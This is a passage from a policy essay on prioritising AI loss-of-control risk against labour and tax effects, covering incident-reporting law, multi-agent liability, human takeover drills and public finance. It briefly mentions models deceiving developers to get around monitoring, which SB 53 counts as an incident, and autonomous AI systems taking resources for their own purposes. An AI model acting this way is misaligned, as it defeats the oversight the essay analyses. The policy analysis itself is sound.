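| 2% | 1% | 0.1 | Labour |
| 2% | 10% | 1.0 | Control |

Control comes first when the chance of the danger, multiplied by the fraction by which a programme would reduce it, is more than 0.001. If the chance were below one in a thousand, even a programme that removed the danger completely would do less good than spending the money on labour.

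Experts disagree about the chance by far more than a factor of two. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues quote two estimates by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In one he suggested telling governments that there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in the other he put the existential threat above 50 per cent. The estimates may differ partly because he had different periods in mind. In the calculation above, the first gives 2.5 units and the second at least 12.5, although extinction would also be far worse than a harm of 500. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the risk might be zero, which would make the product zero.

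A government could argue about tractability for just as long. Cutting a 2 per cent chance by a twentieth lowers it to 1.9 per cent, a change nobody could observe in a single country. The sums also treat the two harms as separate. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the tax office will be too weak to carry out the labour programme, the programme's expected benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Control then comes first, even though the estimated probability of losing control hasn't changed.

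The best use of the first unit of money may not be the best use of the second. If a second unit spent on labour would cut the original harm by only 3 per cent, spending both units on labour would avoid 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 units of harm, while spending one on each problem would avoid 1.0. When the two problems offer similar returns at first and those returns diminish, a government does better to divide its money between them than to spend it all on one.

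Such calculations can show which assumption a disagreement depends on, but not who is right about it, because the assumption is an input to the calculation. A careful economist and a careful safety researcher can agree on all the arithmetic and still rank the two problems differently.

### Who supplies the numbers

A political objection to the exercise is that people in power choose the inputs. A company that sells agents to ministries has reason to report a low chance of losing control of them. A safety organisation that depends on donors may report a high one, and a union may overestimate job losses. Some of these groups have more access to ministers than others, and the claimants and caseworkers who would bear the harm are seldom asked for an estimate. If the benefits agency measures the damage to claimants by counting successful appeals, it leaves out the harm to families who never appealed.

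A minister who refuses to calculate and chooses by instinct still has this power, and still relies on estimates of harm and probability that nobody else can see. If the figures are published, a claimants' charity can at least ask why its members count for so little. It is harder to decide who should have the authority to change the figures after hearing the answer.

Acemoglu's case for democratic voice applies here, but only in part. Voters are entitled to decide how bad it is for a family to lose its income, or for a country to lose its say over its own government. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were more worried about immediate harms, which is part of an answer. But a majority's belief that a loss of control is unlikely doesn't make it less likely, and the people who would have to live with a permanent loss may be too young to vote.

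## What each diagnosis asks governments and organisations to do

A government can act on both problems without ranking them, but each remedy has drawbacks, and several help with only one problem.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Who can act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting with deadlines | Loss of control that outsiders hear about too late | Legislatures, regulators, AI companies | Staff time, and early reports that turn out to be wrong |
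| Identity and records for agents | Loss of control, and deals nobody authorised | Marketplace operators, standards bodies, users of agents | Less privacy, and a burden on small users |
| Liability for what agents do | Careless development and use | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Lawsuits, and caution that blocks useful work |
| Limits on which decisions may be delegated | Passive loss of control, dismissal by software | Legislatures, ministries, employers | Slower and dearer decisions |
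| Retained human expertise | Passive loss of control | The institution and whoever funds it | Salaries that look wasteful in a good year |
| Wage insurance | Labour effects | Governments | Public spending |
| Taxes on capital or AI revenue | Distributional effects | Legislatures and tax authorities | Less investment, or more avoidance |
| Shared ownership | Distributional effects | Governments, companies, pension funds | A state that profits from what it regulates |

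When displaced workers take a lower-paid job, wage insurance pays them part of the difference, usually for a limited period. If a caseworker who earned £32,000 finds work at £24,000 and the scheme covers half the gap, she receives £4,000 a year. The United States ran a small scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Wage insurance would not help graduates who never got a first job, and the clearest signs of harm so far concern such graduates.

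### What the law already requires of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply. The European Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

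Companies that sign the Code must always assess loss of control. But the Code defines this as losing control of a model, so it leaves out the case of a ministry whose AI agents obey their supplier but not Parliament. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to democratic processes, but a developer may know very little about how a ministry uses its model.

The Code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so if the five-day limit had applied, it would have had to report the breach within about 59 days of the break-in instead of 83. The report would have gone to European regulators,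 not to Australia.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary of the reports, starting in January 2027.

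*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law after the attack on Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on kill switches, wider incident reporting and compulsory independent checks. However, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the state's new audit laws don't require any developer to undergo an audit.

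Congress could override some of this. A draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The gaps are larger elsewhere. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

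### What the law requires of employers and public bodies

The EU's AI Act treats software that decides who may receive essential public benefits as high-risk, along with software that employers use to hire or dismiss people. Users of this software will have to keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it, who must be able to override or stop it. These duties are the part of the Act that matters most to a benefits agency, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). Until then, Europeans can rely on the EU's data protection law, which has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people since 2018 but lets national laws authorise exceptions.

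California went further for workers on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone. Business groups had objected that its definitions were too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Act still allows an employer to close a whole department because software can do its work, as long as a person makes the decision.

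Laws on layoffs mostly require notice. Large American employers must usually give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff, whatever its cause, and New York asks them when they file whether automation contributed. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The bill would improve the statistics but would not provide workers with payments or retraining.

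### What governments and companies have only declared

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account of the talks said that AI should remain "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI, but the written statements don't mention this, according to Voice of America (2026). Neither country has accepted an obligation that the other could enforce. Giving an officer ten seconds to approve a target would also technically satisfy the agreement Bessent described.

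Six governments and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. A company could keep its promise to warn the others and still report a breach weeks after finding it, as OpenAI did in Australia.

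### Liability when many agents cause one harm

Suppose a landlord's AI agent wrongly reports that a family missed a payment. A credit company's agent passes the report on without checking it, and the benefits agency's agent suspends the family's support. The family loses its flat, and its losses come to £20,000.

The family must first find out whose agents were involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when thousands of agents interact on a platform, it may be impossible to trace harm to any one person's choices. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing a marketplace link every agent to a verifiable principal, and that each organisation cryptographically sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature stops an organisation from later producing a different record, though it doesn't prove that the signed one is true.

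A court would then ask whether each agent had kept to its task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using the log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. If the agent had worked only as a tool, ordinary product law would apply. If it had strayed on its own, Yao would apply the law on employers, who are generally liable for a worker's small detour but not for a larger departure, known as a "frolic". This rule works poorly for AI because the further an agent strays, the weaker the claim against the organisation using it. Yao therefore also relies on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect even if it was careful.

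Suppose the court finds the landlord 50 per cent responsible, the agency 30 per cent and the credit company 20 per cent, but the credit company is bankrupt. The amount the family receives then depends on the rule for sharing damages.

| Rule | Landlord finally pays | Agency finally pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | £10,000 | £6,000 | £16,000 |
| The family may claim everything from one party, here the agency, which then recovers the landlord's share | £10,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
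| The solvent parties divide the missing share in proportion to their own | £12,500 | £7,500 | £20,000 |

The last two rules protect the family better, and they give the agency a reason not to deal with agents whose owners it can't identify. But the family could still lose if its own budgeting agent had missed a deadline, because many American states reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault and award nothing once that share passes about half. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) studies how mock jurors respond to such "liability cliffs".

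These rules all assume that somebody was at fault. When landlords' agents and the agency's agents push rents up together, each may have followed reasonable instructions, so a negligence claim would fail. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. A legislature could similarly make the operator of a rental marketplace liable for harm its agents cause collectively, and the operator could recover the cost through fees.

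In an open environment there is no operator to sue, but a levy on agents could fund compensation for victims. Britain has a similar scheme for road accidents, where drivers must have insurance and insurers jointly fund compensation for people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A levy would compensate victims more reliably than lawsuits, but unless it rose with an agent's record of harm, careful users would subsidise careless ones.

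### Testing whether an institution can take a function back

The AI Act will require someone at the agency to be able to stop the software, but it won't require anyone to be able to decide claims afterwards. The World Internet Conference recommends keeping human takeover and rollback possible where harm would be hard to reverse, but an agency could write this into a plan without knowing whether it would work. British regulators already make banks decide how long each important service can be down without causing intolerable harm, and test whether they can restore it within that time. The agency could do the same with three drills, one for each part of the definition of control.

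To test whether the minister can still set goals, the ministry would make a small change to a real rule. An auditor would then submit test claims that the change affects and count the days until the agents decide nearly all of them correctly. To test whether the minister can find out what the agency does, the auditor would pick 50 closed claims at random, and staff would have to establish the reason for each decision from stored records without asking the agents.

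The takeover drill would test whether she can correct the agency when the agents are the problem. The auditor would have the agents switched off in one district for two weeks without warning. Caseworkers would decide claims from the original papers, without seeing the agents' drafts, and an independent panel would mark their decisions. The ministry should set the pass marks in advance and let the auditor report to Parliament, because otherwise it could choose a standard to fit the results. Some claimants would wait longer during the drill, so urgent cases would need an exemption.

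Passing in one district does not show that the agency could cope everywhere. If it had kept a hundred caseworkers, they could run a small district indefinitely, but in a nationwide failure they would settle only 200 of each day's 4,000 claims. Even if each caseworker trained ten recruits in the first six months, about 475,000 claims would pile up before the recruits could help.

A cruder fallback might work much better. If the agency could pay nine in ten claims provisionally, under a simple fixed rule, people would have to decide only 400 a day. The backlog would reach 25,000 after six months, and the caseworkers and their trained recruits would clear it in about three weeks. Some provisional payments would be wrong, and the agency would have to recover or write off the money. This would cost much less than keeping 2,000 caseworkers in reserve, but it would work only if somebody had written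 and tested the rule beforehand.

### Public revenue when wages shrink

AI could raise productivity without raising tax revenue to match, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, point out. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what a government could do if machines came to perform nearly all valuable work. They show that in their model the most a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

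labour's share ÷ (1 + ε × labour's share)

where ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the results are:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

The United States collects about 25 per cent of its output in taxes of all kinds. If labour's share of output fell to 20 per cent, even a 91 per cent tax on wages couldn't raise that much. Output might grow so fast that wage taxes still brought in more money than today, but that money would be a shrinking share of output.

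Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax. Raising as much as the United States now collects in tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent, added to the price of everything people buy. In their model, this has the same effect as a 27 per cent tax on wages and a one-off 27 per cent tax on existing wealth. People who live off capital would therefore pay the tax when they spend.

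A tax on the ordinary return to capital also reaches them but discourages saving. Someone who invests £100 at 5 per cent has £432 after 30 years. If the government takes two fifths of the return each year, the investor has £243. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for rents, meaning profits above what was needed to attract the investment, such as those of a monopoly. A government can tax rents heavily without deterring investment, provided it can tell them apart from ordinary returns.

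The same reasoning applies to a token tax, a tax on the text and other output that AI models generate. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's AI subscription but exempt a factory's agents, because taxing business use makes production less efficient. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) opposes taxing the use of AI, but Amodei has discussed a token tax. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and company profits.

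At a later stage, autonomous AI systems might use most resources for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then not cover most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare deciding how much to tax the systems to harvesting a forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent.

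Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax alone would fall hardest on them. Korinek and Lockwood propose to offset this by using the revenue to pay everyone an equal sum. But if most people lived on such payments, taxing their spending would only recover some of the money the state had paid them. The net revenue would come from the owners of capital, and the government would still depend on them more than on its citizens, which is the danger illustrated by the comparison with oil states.

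Publicly owned shares in AI companies would avoid some of these problems. A national fund would earn little if AI disappointed but a great deal if it transformed the economy, which is when wage taxes would raise too little. The government would have to buy the shares before their price reflected that success.

### Where the two agendas help and hinder each other

Keeping caseworkers serves both agendas because it protects their jobs and leaves the agency with a fallback. Staffing figures can also be a warning sign of a loss of control. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) found that as agents prove useful, people slowly hand over authority they never meant to give. The researchers want monitors independent of the AI companies to look for signs of this, including in budgets and procurement records. Monitors would have reason to visit a ministry that doubled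 its spending on agents while halving its review team.

Some support for workers can be designed to work even when government reacts slowly. Liu, writing about robots, argues that slow institutions are a deeper problem than job loss, because institutions determine whether anybody notices the damage and limits it. Liu proposes adjustment funds that pay out automatically. For example, Parliament could decide now that support begins whenever paid hours in an occupation fall by 10 per cent within a year. The ministry would need reliable figures, but no new decision during a crisis.

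The agendas conflict when a rule protects jobs without giving people time to think. Suppose a law required a person to approve each of the agency's 20,000 daily decisions. Its 40 reviewers would have about 50 seconds for each one, which would make the approval a formality. If the agency kept all 2,000 caseworkers, they could spend 42 minutes on each decision. That would be enough for proper oversight, as long as they still knew how to decide claims, but it would use up the savings that had justified buying the agents. A union might reasonably accept a staffing level in between, while a minister concerned only with control might prefer a hundred experts to a thousand people who approve decisions without examining them.

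Taxes and shared ownership can also conflict with control. A tax on business use of AI might give institutions time to adapt. Korinek and Lockwood argue against such a tax, but their argument leaves out the risks that slower adoption could reduce. A state that owned a large stake in AI companies would lose money whenever its regulator stopped a dangerous model. Norway's oil fund limits this sort of conflict by investing only abroad, but a country that wanted a share of its own AI industry couldn't do the same.

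The hardest choice is how widely to allow access to AI. A claimant with a capable agent can challenge a refusal she would once have accepted, and a small landlord can compete with a large one. But millions of cheap agents also mean more appeals than officials can read and more dealings with agents whose owners are unknown. Licensing only a few suppliers would make agents easier to trace, but it would also enrich those suppliers. A government could instead leave access open and require proof of whom an agent represents only when it signs a contract, moves money or files a claim. People without identity papers would then need another way to do these things, such as seeing a caseworker in person.
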